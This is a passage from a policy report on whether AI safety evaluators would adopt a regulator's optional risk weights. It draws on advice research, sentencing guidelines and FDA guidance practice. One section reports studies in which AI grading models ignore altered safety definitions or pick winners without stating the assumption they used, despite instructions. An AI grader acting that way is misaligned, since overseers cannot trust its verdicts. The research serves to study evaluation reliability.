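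It is harder to say how much of this discounting is a mistake. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, points out that many experimenters supply expert advisers. Participants in those experiments should give the advice more than half the weight, so even equal weighting counts as discounting. Where researchers can work out the ideal weight, as Yaniv and Kleinberger could, participants still give advice less weight than they should. But the same thesis, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that people bring habits from everyday life, where trusting too readily can have very bad consequences. An evaluator has similar grounds for caution if it suspects that a regulator is under political pressure.

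If evaluators behaved like these participants, with a λ between 0.2 and 0.3, Model M would score about 61 and pass. The guidance would have shifted every evaluator's score without changing any conclusion. Guidance might still be useful across many models, since a λ of 0.25 cuts a single evaluator's typical error from 10 points to 7.6. With four independent evaluators, the same λ achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in expected squared error.

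An average λ can hide differences between evaluators, though. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model of advice-taking, a person first declines the advice, adopts it fully or decides to compromise, and only those who compromise then choose how far to move. Ten evaluators with an average λ of 0.3 might all move 30 percent of the way, and all ten would pass Model M. Or three might adopt the guidance fully while seven ignore it, in which case three would fail the model and the result would depend on which evaluator the developer hired.

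People also tend to give advice less weight the further it lies from their first opinion. If a regulator wants evaluators to go from 25 to 40 percent but suggests 60, expecting them to compromise, they might dismiss the figure instead. Any who adopted it in full would overshoot.

Laboratory experiments differ from AI assessments in ways that could raise or lower λ. Participants usually make quick estimates alone and can ignore the adviser without consequences, whereas an evaluator works in an organisation, has weeks to think and may need the regulator's approval to stay in business. A λ of 0.2 to 0.3 is a reasonable starting forecast for a body like the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no power over private evaluators, but it is probably too low for an agency that can suspend them.

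*Trust is a two way street* examines whether people rely more on an adviser who shows trust in them, even though that trust reveals little about how accurate the advice is. If they do, more evaluators might follow a regulator's suggested weights if it tells them they are free to depart from them.

### Why a number pulls even when people reject it

Discounting suggests that a regulator's number will have too little effect. But research on anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to drift towards a number they have just considered, suggests that it may have some effect even when it deserves none.

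*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies in which experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after considering a sentencing demand. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that the demand had been set at random. In the third, participants threw dice to produce it themselves. Their sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies.

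*Anchoring effect*, a book chapter by the same researchers, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. The sentences therefore differed by about a third of the 22-month gap between the demands, which is at least as large a shift as people usually make in response to advice. Mussweiler and colleagues count anchoring among the most robust effects in the study of judgment. Other experimenters found it in simulated civil cases, where students awarded more compensation when the plaintiff asked for more.

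If evaluators reacted as those judges did, they would give cyber a weight about 7 points higher when guidance suggested 40 percent than when it suggested 20, regardless of the evidence for either figure. Stating that the number is optional may satisfy a court, but it would probably not remove this effect, since the legal professionals in the second study were influenced by a number they knew was meaningless. A regulator with only a rough idea of the right weight should therefore hesitate to publish a precise one.

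An evaluator could reduce the problem by writing down its own weights before it reads the guidance. The number in the guidance might still influence it, but the regulator would have the starting figure it needs to see how far the evaluator moved and to calculate λ.

### Criteria that bend to fit a favourite

People can also change how much weight they give different criteria to reach the conclusion they want. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen describe three studies in which participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs associated with one gender. Participants redefined success at the job to require whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured gender had, rather than claiming that the men and women had different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

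An evaluator that hoped to keep a client could weight the results in the client's favor without feeling dishonest. If the client's model did badly on cyber and well on safeguards, the evaluator might come to believe that safeguards matter more. It might come to believe the opposite about capability when another client's results were reversed. Each report might contain a sensible argument, and only someone who read both would notice that the evaluator had switched the weights.

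The evaluator can easily remedy this by fixing the weights of its criteria before it sees any scores and, if possible, before a developer hires it. An IVO could do so by filing the weights with its SB 813 application. Three studies of job applicants are weak evidence for a policy on AI, and professional evaluators may be harder to sway than the participants were. But a regulator can justify early commitment without those studies, because it also makes later changes to the weights visible.

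Early commitment and guidance serve different purposes, because an evaluator may fix bad weights early or depart selectively from good guidance. If λ is 0.8 for models from companies that do not pay the evaluator and 0.2 for those from its client, a regulator should worry about the difference even if the average looks good.

### When the regulator wants something else

So far we have treated the regulator as an adviser who may be mistaken but wants the same thing as the evaluator. But officials may have other aims. They would take much of the blame for a disaster and little for the late release of a useful product, so they might want evaluators to give danger more weight than the evidence supports. A government that hopes to attract AI companies might want them to give it less.

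In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of what a listener can learn from such an adviser. It covers cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, not binding and impossible to prove. Suppose the regulator knows the right weight for cyber, while evaluators know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The evaluators also know that the regulator wants them to use a weight 10 percentage points above the right one.

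Exact numbers then become useless. If evaluators believed them, the regulator would add 10 points to each. Evaluators would learn to subtract 10, and the regulator would have a reason to add more. The regulator can credibly convey only whether the right weight is below or above 30 percent. Evaluators respond to "below" with 15 percent and to "above" with 65, the middle of each range. If the right weight is exactly 30, the regulator wants them to use 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message over the other. If the right weight is 20, the regulator wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly reports "below."

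As the regulator's aims move away from the evaluators', its messages become less precise. Once the regulator wants a weight 25 points higher than the evaluators do, its messages convey no information. This threshold depends on how uncertain the evaluators are. If they already know that the right weight is between 20 and 60 percent, a gap of 10 points, a quarter of that range, is enough to make the guidance uninformative. Well-informed evaluators therefore have the most reason to ignore a regulator whose aims differ from theirs, and they may be right to do so.

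Real guidance is rarely pure cheap talk. A regulator can publish the evidence behind a weight for evaluators to check. It also issues guidance repeatedly and can lose its reputation, so the second half of Yaniv and Kleinberger's account, on reputation, applies too. Finally, an agency with licensing powers can get evaluators to adopt a weight they do not believe is right, in which case a high λ reflects fear and is not evidence for the weight.

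### Whether AI graders follow stated weights

Evaluators often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people cannot read them all. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that safety evaluation at scale depends almost entirely on such graders. Experiments from 2026 show that pasting the regulator's weights into a grader's instructions does not reliably give a λ of 1.

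Alloula and colleagues gave 13 AI graders altered definitions of safety. Under one definition, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral mentions of sensitive topics were unsafe. On 779 prompts in four languages, the graders changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required changing more than 15 percent. They were about as accurate with the original definition as with none, which suggests that they were applying standards learned in training.

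The graders understood the instructions. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts. An evaluator could also use neutral labels, but making a grader easier to steer also makes it easier to mislead. The experiment tested definitions, not weights, so one third is only a rough hint of λ's value.

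AI graders also differ in how much weight they give each attribute of an answer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI graders compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. With two erratic graders excluded, graders that preferred different answers overall still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. The study then estimated how much each attribute counted in each grader's overall choices, and these weights were stable within a grader but differed between graders. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2 percent), so differences in how graders judge the attributes also explain part of the disagreement.

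If nobody states how to trade one criterion against another, a grader may make up its own rule without saying so. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers in which each was better on at least one criterion, so the winner depended on how the criteria were weighted. With no trade-off rule, the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it had used. When the researchers told it to withhold a verdict in such cases, it never picked a winner, so an explicit rule can work very well on a strong grader.

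Weaker graders did worse. Six smaller models, running without step-by-step reasoning, picked winners in 9 to 81 percent of 1,345 conflicts, although their instructions forbade it. Whenever a model chose the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, that answer had won on more criteria, which is the same result as weighting the criteria equally. In separate runs with reasoning switched on, violations almost disappeared. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar problem in a small model that graded medical answers. When they reversed the meaning of a criterion, the model reversed its verdict only 16.8 percent of the time for answers from one model and 32.2 percent for answers from another.

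Evaluators can also mistake random variation for adoption. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, an older model, compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Rerunning it with identical instructions changed the outcome on 21.2 percent of the prompts. Switching to instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9 percent, only 6.7 points more than the average when each setup was rerun unchanged. The overall score barely moved. Running each version only once would have made the new instructions' effect look about four times as large as it was.

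The surest way to apply weights is to have the AI grader score each criterion separately and ordinary software multiply the scores by the weights. Cao and colleagues did this with weights fitted to each dataset's reference verdicts, and average agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent. For three of the four graders they compared, this also worked better than naming the same six criteria in the instructions, and for the fourth the two methods performed almost equally well. In one case, naming the criteria improved a grader's verdicts although its apparent weights moved away from the target.

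Software makes λ nominally equal to 1, but the scores can still keep it from being 1 in practice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) explains that a grader may score good and bad answers far apart on one criterion and close together on another, so two criteria with equal weights contribute unequally to the total. Scores for different criteria can also move together. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 language models that graded essays and found that adjusting a model's internal representation of one criterion changed its scores generally, not just on that criterion. Those models had not been trained to follow instructions, so current graders may do better.

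Pan and colleagues found a related problem with human preferences. They used 23 pairs of answers on which four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Even under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. It had followed the rule every time, but its own scores showed no conflict where the people had seen one. Similarly, an evaluator might leave the cyber weight alone but raise the cyber score.

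Asking a grader which criterion mattered most is a poor check. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute models named as the reason for a choice matched the one inferred from their behaviour only 61 percent of the time. The grader's behaviour is a better guide, and a simple weighted sum can describe it well. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that such a sum accounted for 90 percent of the variation in one model's scores for job candidates.

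None of these experiments gave a grader numerical weights and measured how closely its conclusions followed them. An evaluator could run that test by having the grader score the same answers several times with a cyber weight of 20 percent in the instructions and several times with 40 percent, then estimating the weight the grader actually used in each condition. If the estimates differed by 5 percentage points instead of the instructed 20, the grader's λ would be about 0.25.

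## What optional guidance did to real decisions

People in laboratory experiments usually move only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards the advice they are given. Judges and patent examiners have worked with official guidance for decades, in decisions that can send someone to prison or leave a company without a patent. Economists and lawyers have studied how closely they follow it, whether the effect lasts and, in a few cases, whether their decisions get better.

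### When binding guidelines became optional

American federal judges once chose sentences almost freely. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, cites research from 1974 in which a defendant who got three years from one judge would have got twenty from another. In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines give a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Judges had to stay within the range in most cases, and their sentences became more alike. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith estimated that in 25 cities the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17 percent in 1986–1987 to 11 percent in 1988–1993.

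In January 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range before choosing a sentence. In December 2007 the court held in *Gall* that appeals courts must defer to trial judges who went outside the range, and in *Kimbrough* that judges could do so because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy. Yang calculates that appeals courts overturned 36 percent of the sentencing decisions they reviewed in 2006 and 26 percent in 2008.

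To see what judges did with this freedom, Yang matched the Commission's sentencing records, which omit the judge's name, with other records that include it. Most federal courthouses assign cases at random, so the judges there should see similar defendants. She tested this by comparing the age, sex, race, education and number of dependants of each judge's defendants, and dropped the courthouses that failed the test. That left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses.

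She then estimated how much longer a defendant's sentence would be under a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, after allowing for the offence, the criminal record and the defendant's characteristics. She made a similar estimate for lenient judges and sentences below the range, excluding reductions that prosecutors had requested for defendants who helped them.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Harsher judge: extra months, all cases | Harsher judge: extra months, no mandatory minimum charged | Lenient judge: extra chance of a sentence below the range |
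|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | Binding, deferential appeals | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – January 2005 | Binding, strict appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 – November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009 | Advisory, deferential appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

Yang concludes that the differences between judges doubled. She reports the same result in the published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants. But in the 2013 figures, half of the increase in the sentence-length gap between judges came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. The gap grew by a third between the last binding period and the last advisory one, but it hardly changed in cases without a mandatory minimum, where judges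 have the most control.

Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi, in the *Yale Law Journal*, criticised studies of *Booker* for failing to separate the decision's effects from surrounding events and trends. Their own research, which followed cases from arrest to sentencing, found no evidence that racial disparity had risen since the decision. Their criticism of method also applies to Yang's headline figure, although racial disparity is a separate question from whether judges had come to differ more from one another in their sentencing.

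The last column of the table is better evidence that optional guidelines mattered less than binding ones. Judges differed least in how often they went below the range when appeals courts reviewed them most strictly, and the differences more than doubled once judges were free to depart from it. But Yang cites earlier research on ten Boston judges in which some still went below the range about as often as before, in around 16 percent of cases, while others did so in up to 53 percent.

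Judges appointed after *Booker* were almost 5 percentage points more likely than colleagues appointed before it to sentence below the guideline range without a prosecutor's request, and 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it. Yang thinks the guidelines were a weaker anchor for judges who had never had to follow them. If so, evidence from the first years after *Booker* overstates how well guidance works when it has been optional from the start.

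Judges can also agree with one another while moving away from the guidance. The U.S. Sentencing Commission later compared judges in 30 large cities, and Law360 reports that the differences between judges grew in most of them. In Oklahoma City the differences shrank, but average sentences went from more than 7 percent below the guidelines in 2007–2011 to more than 19 percent below in 2011–2017. A regulator that looked only at whether evaluators agreed would miss a similar move away from its guidance.

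Judges in some courthouses still sentence very differently from one another. In *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared 873 federal judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In seven of the 159 courthouses, every judge had the same median sentence, and in another 30 the medians were within six months of each other. In five, the medians differed by more than 60 months. Part of the variation reflects courthouse size, since a courthouse with more judges is more likely to have one with an extreme median.

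### The step that judges stopped using

Until recently, the federal guidelines manual set out three steps for judges. They calculated the sentencing range, considered the manual's list of reasons for leaving it, and then considered the broader factors in the sentencing statute. A sentence outside the range was a "departure" if the judge relied on the manual's list and a "variance" if the judge relied on the statute.

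The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) reports that judges used departures steadily less after *Booker* as variances became more common. The Supreme Court sped this up in *Irizarry* (2008) by holding that judges need not give the parties advance notice of a variance, although the rules required it for many departures. From 1 November 2025, the Commission removed the second step, in which judges considered departures, and deleted most of the listed departures, keeping the one for defendants who help prosecutors.

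The Commission did not intend the change to affect outcomes. Judges can still rely on the facts that used to justify a departure, and the Commission planned to preserve the deleted provisions in an appendix. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) presents the amendment as an update to match what courts were already doing.

The same could happen to an AI regulator that listed good reasons to depart from its recommended weightings. If evaluators could also depart for any other reason, with less paperwork, most would probably stop using the list. The regulator would then learn less about why they disagreed with the weightings, unless it asked for the same record in either case.

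### How much the guidance itself did

A judge who gives the recommended sentence may have chosen it without the guidance. Compliance rates are therefore a poor measure of influence. An evaluator that always gave cyber 40 percent of the weight would appear to follow guidance that suggested 40 percent. To separate influence from agreement, researchers need instances in which the recommendation changed for a reason unrelated to the facts of the case.

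*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) used calculation mistakes to study whether Maryland's voluntary sentencing guidelines influence judges. Court staff and lawyers work out the recommended sentence on a worksheet, and about one worksheet in ten contained a mistake. If judges gave longer sentences when a mistake had raised the recommendation, and shorter ones when a mistake had lowered it, the recommendation itself was affecting them.

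Non-binding sentencing recommendations did affect judges' decisions, but the effect depended on the crime. In the working paper that preceded their article, Bushway and colleagues estimated that for drug crimes the recommendation's direct effect was about half as large as a simple comparison of recommendations and sentences would suggest. The other half was agreement that would have existed without the recommendation. They found the same for violent crimes when a mistake made the recommendation too high, but judges followed the recommendation more closely when a mistake made it too low. For property crimes they found no direct effect.

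The guidelines' recommendations had more influence on sentences for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges handle so many property cases that they do not need the recommended sentence. There was also tentative evidence that parole boards later undid some of the guidelines' influence.

Arithmetic mistakes are not perfectly random. They may be more common in complicated cases, and a judge or lawyer may notice a large one and correct for it. Still, the design is closer to an experiment than most. It also shows the danger of guidance, because the judges who responded to the number were responding to a mistake.

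*The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, a broader study of American states, found that introducing voluntary guidelines, or presumptive ones that judges should normally follow, could contribute to shorter sentences, smaller differences between judges and smaller racial disparities.

One comparison is with patent examiners, who had to apply a vague legal standard. In 2014 the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* made it harder to patent software that carries out an abstract idea, without defining the term. *Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020) studied the effect on 33 areas of technology. In the 18 months after the decision, the chance that an examiner would reject an invention as ineligible in the first response rose by 31 percent, and the variation between examiners rose by 26 percent.

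The office then issued a memo in 2018 telling examiners what evidence they needed before calling part of an invention routine. In January 2019 it issued further guidance that sorted abstract ideas into a few categories and told examiners to allow inventions that put such an idea to practical use. A year later, first-response rejections in the affected areas had fallen by 25 percent and the variation between examiners by 44 percent.

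Toole and Pairolero compared technology areas affected by *Alice* with others that it had barely affected. After the 2018 memo, variation fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the USPTO concludes that the memo had no distinct effect. After the 2019 guidance, variation fell much more in the affected areas. Without the comparison group, the office could easily have attributed a general trend to the memo.

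The size of the improvement depends on how one measures variation. The law firm Mintz (2020) quotes the office's definition as the variation between examiners in the proportion of rejections, which could mean a variance or a standard deviation. If every examiner rejected a quarter fewer applications, the standard deviation would fall by 25 percent and the variance by 44 percent (1 − 0.75²), but the ratio between the strictest and most lenient examiners' rejection rates would stay the same. If the office used a variance, this uniform fall in rejections alone could explain the whole drop.

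There are other reasons for caution. The USPTO's own economists assessed the guidance, and the office announced the results as proof of "greater predictability and certainty". Examiners are also employees, so the office can instruct them. They may also agree with one another and still be wrong. IPWatchdog's *A Look at the Data* (2020) raises the question of what the results mean if the courts do not support the guidance. In *Cleveland Clinic v. True Health* (2019), the appeals court for patents wrote that it was not bound by the office's eligibility guidance, so a patent granted under that guidance may fail in court.

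### How use faded, and how advice provided cover

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The score predicted whether a defendant would miss court or commit another crime before trial. By default, judges were to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring payment, but they could override this by giving a reason. The policy resembles the "comply or explain" rules used for companies.

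Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail in response to risk assessments, but releases rose only slightly, and the judges returned to their old habits over time. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose, contrary to the hope that better predictions would allow more releases without harming the public. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

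The results in Virginia were similar. The state gives judges a score for the risk that people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes will offend again, and recommends alternatives to prison for those with low scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, so judges were clearly using the scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

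Judges departed from the risk scores partly because they weighed youth differently. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. Judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. They kept doing so, and gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied. The judges were also trying to punish people according to their guilt, which the score ignored, so a researcher who measured only reoffending would call this leniency a mistake.

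The same could happen with AI evaluators. If a regulator's guidance gave no weight to a developer's honesty during testing, evaluators who thought it important would find ways to count it. They might openly depart from the guidance, or quietly give the developer a lower score for safeguards. Frequent departures in one direction may therefore mean that the guidance omits something evaluators have good reason to care about.

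Kentucky judges also followed the default unevenly. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges also changed their behaviour much more in some counties than in others. Optional advice can therefore create new differences even if it is the same for everyone.

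In a later working paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky began recommending release for some scores but not others after the law changed, so she could compare cases on either side of the cutoff before and after the change. For borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40 percent.

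Her results are consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect themselves from blame. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but few people notice when a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame if the defendant commits a crime, so it can change the decision even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

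### How large the effects were

These studies measure different things, so their results do not fit on one scale. But some imply a rough adoption rate (λ), because if everyone moves the same fraction (λ) of the way towards one recommendation, the standard deviation of their decisions shrinks to (1 − λ) of what it was.

| Decision | What changed | Rough λ | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal sentences under binding guidelines | Expected difference between judges fell from 17 to 11 percent | 0.35 | Other reforms came at the same time |
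| Federal sentences after *Booker* | Harsher judges' extra months rose from 2.6 or 4.0 to 5.3 | See below | Half of the rise came before *Booker* |
| Maryland drug sentences | About half of the link between recommendation and sentence was causal | Not comparable | Mistakes may not be random |
| Patent rejections after the 2019 guidance | Variation between examiners fell by 44 percent | 0.44, or 0.25 if the office measured a variance | The office assessed its own guidance |
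| Kentucky bail | Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 40 percent in borderline cases | Not comparable | Effects of the wider policy faded |
| Virginia sentences | Sentences moved with the score, but reoffending did not clearly fall | Not comparable | Judges had aims that the score ignored |

The binding federal guidelines removed only about a third of the difference between judges. They left judges a range to choose from, and judges still had to decide the facts that determined the range.

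Combining the first two rows gives a rough λ for the years after *Booker*. If binding guidelines had a λ of 0.35 and differences between judges then grew by a third, the advisory guidelines had a λ of about 0.14. If differences doubled, λ would be about −0.3, meaning judges were further apart than before there were any guidelines. That is possible, but it seems more likely that something else also pushed them apart. The calculation is only a plausibility check because it mixes studies that used different samples and measures.

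Part of what looked like the judges' response to guidance may have come from prosecutors. Yang found signs that prosecutors brought charges carrying mandatory minimum sentences selectively, depending on which judge had the case. When she left out cases with such charges, the estimated differences in sentence length fell by between a fifth and a half.

On this evidence, a λ of 0.2 to 0.4 is reasonable for optional guidance in its first years, and a lower figure is reasonable later unless the regulator keeps the guidance in use. The upper end comes from an agency guiding its own staff, so a regulator with no power over evaluators should plan for the lower end.

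### What carries over to frontier AI

The finding that best applies to AI evaluators is that optional numbers influence experienced professionals' important decisions. Studies of judges and patent examiners have found this using different methods, and experiments on anchoring support it. It would be surprising if AI evaluators were not influenced too.

The Maryland results suggest that evaluators may be even more open to influence than judges. Judges ignored the recommendation in property cases, which they saw often, and relied on it more for rare and complicated crimes. For an evaluator, almost every frontier model is a rare and complicated case. But an evaluator with little experience will also find it harder to notice that a suggested weight is wrong, so the guidance would have the most influence where its mistakes are hardest to catch.

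The small number of assessments makes the effect much harder to see. Yang left out judges who sentenced fewer than 25 people a year because she could not estimate their habits reliably. An evaluator that reports on five frontier models a year would fall well below that cutoff. The models may also differ more from one another than drug cases do.

Developers also don't choose evaluators at random. If one evaluator passes most of its models and another fails most of them, the first may be more lenient, or developers with safer models may prefer it. Yang could rule out the second kind of explanation only because a court clerk or a computer had assigned the cases. The California panel's idea of having the state assign evaluators would help if the state assigned them at random.

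Evaluators and regulators also rarely learn whether a conclusion was right. Virginia could count how many people reoffended, and Kentucky could count missed court dates. If an evaluator passes a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been safe, the safeguards may have held, or nobody may have tried hard enough to misuse it. If the evaluator fails a model and the developer holds it back, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm.

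In both states, the advice changed decisions without clearly improving results, and researchers discovered this only by looking at outcomes. An AI regulator that had only adoption rates could believe for years that its guidance was working.

Another difference is that developers often choose and pay their evaluators, while defendants do neither with federal judges, who serve for life. The field studies therefore probably understate how selectively evaluators would use optional weights. Prosecutors appear to have adjusted their charges to the judge they got, even though they could not choose the judge. A developer can choose the evaluator and also negotiate which version of the model the evaluator tests, for how long and for which risks.

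The cover that Albright found could help or harm safety. An evaluator that wants to fail a client's model could resist soft pressure more easily by saying that the regulator's weights left it little choice. But guidance that favored release would give an evaluator cover for passing a dangerous model. If a disaster followed, the evaluator could say that it had used the official weights. The second effect may be stronger, because passing a model also pleases the client. A regulator that is unsure how much weight to give safeguards should therefore take more care to avoid setting it too high than too low.

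The speed of change in AI makes fading harder to interpret. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia drifted back to habits much older than the scores. Evaluators of frontier models have only a few years of habits to return to, so guidance might last longer. But a weight that suited one year's models may be wrong for the next year's, and a good evaluator should then stop using it. If λ fell from 0.4 to 0.2 within a year, the regulator would have to read evaluators' reasons to tell whether they had become careless or had noticed before it did that the weights were out of date.

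## Publishing the guidance and protecting what must stay secret

Evaluators can tell that a suggested weight is out of date only if they know what it is and why the regulator chose it. The regulator therefore has to publish its suggested weights, and any changes to them, with reasons. It also has to decide what to leave out, because some of the material behind an assessment could help an attacker or spoil a test.

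### From draft to final version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lost the aflatoxin case in 1987, now has detailed rules on issuing guidance. According to an FDA manual, the rules began with a 1995 petition from a group of Indiana medical device manufacturers, who wanted consistent guidance across the agency. The FDA adopted a policy in 1997. Later that year, Congress told the agency to turn the policy into a regulation, which it published in 2000.

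The regulation, reproduced in the FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), sorts guidance into two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a legal requirement, changes that are more than minor, complex scientific issues and highly controversial ones. The FDA announces a Level 1 draft, posts it online and invites comments. It may also hold public meetings or consult an advisory committee. It then reviews the comments and publishes a final version. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes. The FDA can publish and apply Level 2 guidance at once and take comments afterwards. It can also apply Level 1 guidance immediately if consulting first is not feasible or appropriate.

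A first set of weights for AI evaluators would clearly belong in Level 1. The regulator might need the faster route if a new model had a dangerous capability that the guidance did not cover. It should then set the emergency weights to expire, perhaps after six months, so that they do not become permanent without debate.

An agency can also avoid consultation by calling a large change minor. Eurofins, a laboratory testing company, writes that the FDA's medical device center began using Level 2 guidance for substantial updates in early 2026. An AI regulator could guard against this by consulting on any change that reverses the result for a model in its set of past cases. Cutting the cyber weight below about 29 percent would reverse the result for Model M, so it would require consultation.

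The FDA's regulation does not require the agency to give reasons for its guidance or publish replies to comments. Weighting guidance needs both, because weights are partly value judgments. The draft could explain the cyber weight like this:

> Cyber capability has a weight of 40 percent. Every panel member thought that going from 0 to 100 on the cyber scale mattered most. On average, they thought the same change on the biology scale mattered half as much. The agency would lower the cyber weight if it had good evidence that thieves were unlikely to obtain a model or use it in attacks.

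A draft that suggests a weight of 40 percent will probably anchor the comments, so that people argue for 35 or 45 and few consider 20. The FDA may seek outside views before it writes a draft, and an AI regulator could likewise ask evaluators at that stage what weights they would choose. After the consultation, it should reply to each main argument and explain what it changed. The number of replies on each side would be a poor guide, since developers and their trade associations could easily outnumber the few dozen evaluators.

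FDA guidance must show its date, the office that issued it, the people and activity it applies to, any document it replaces and a prominent statement that it is not binding. It cannot use words such as "must" or "required" except to describe a legal requirement. A regulator should also number each version of the weights in its guidance and ask evaluators to name the version they used, since two reports may differ only because the guidance changed between them.

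A change log would let readers follow the changes without comparing whole documents. An entry might be:

> Version 1.1 (3 March 2027) reduces the weight for cyber from 40 to 35 percent and raises the weight for safeguards from 15 to 20 percent, because new evidence indicates that developers detect most attempted thefts. In the worked example, Model M's score rises from 57 to 59, but it still fails.

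### One public place, and advice to a single evaluator

The FDA keeps a list of all its guidance online and adds new documents within 30 days. Once a year it publishes a full list showing what it has added and withdrawn. Anyone can comment on any document at any time, propose a new one or submit a draft.

Private advice is harder to handle. The FDA's definition of guidance excludes communications to individual people or firms, so the FDA does not have to list a letter answering one company's question. It is not allowed to use such letters to announce new expectations to a broad audience, but it can still tell one company something that competitors would like to know.

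This gap matters more because there are so few AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator asks whether it may give biology 35 percent of the weight for a model designed for laboratory work, and an official replies that this seems sensible. That evaluator now knows how the regulator would react, while others may avoid the same departure for fear of losing their designation. The regulator should publish the question and answer alongside its other guidance, with the names removed. If the details would reveal an unreleased product, the regulator could wait until its release.

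### When the regulator's own staff depart

Companies may use an alternative to the FDA's guidance without permission, as long as the alternative complies with the law. FDA employees may depart from guidance "only with appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence", according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026. The FDA explained in the Federal Register (2000) that it wanted its staff to apply the law consistently.

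A similar rule at an AI regulator would cover government testers who use the weights and officials who review outside evaluators' reports. If the guidance accepted reasoned departures, an official who wanted to reject a report for using 35 percent would have to write down why and persuade a supervisor. The rule would protect evaluators from officials who privately demanded more than the guidance recommended.

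The FDA's rule appears to affect what staff do. According to a comment in a document from ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, FDA lawyers use the rule to force a review of decisions that depart from guidance, and staff take it seriously. But if a review is slow or unpleasant enough, officials will stop departing from the guidance, making it binding in practice. An AI regulator should keep the review short and count how often supervisors refuse to allow departures.

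Anyone who thinks an FDA employee has treated guidance as binding can complain to the employee's supervisor, then to more senior managers or an ombudsman. An AI evaluator might not complain to managers who control its designation, so it should be able to go straight to an ombudsman outside their office.

### Unpublished policy in court

In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Home Office had unlawfully detained foreign nationals who had completed their prison sentences and were awaiting deportation. The Home Office had applied an unpublished policy that was inconsistent with its published one, as the UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) explains. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret foreign nationals detention policy was “serious abuse of power”* (2011), the court also called the Home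 Office's conduct a serious abuse of power. But the detainees received only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained them under the published policy.

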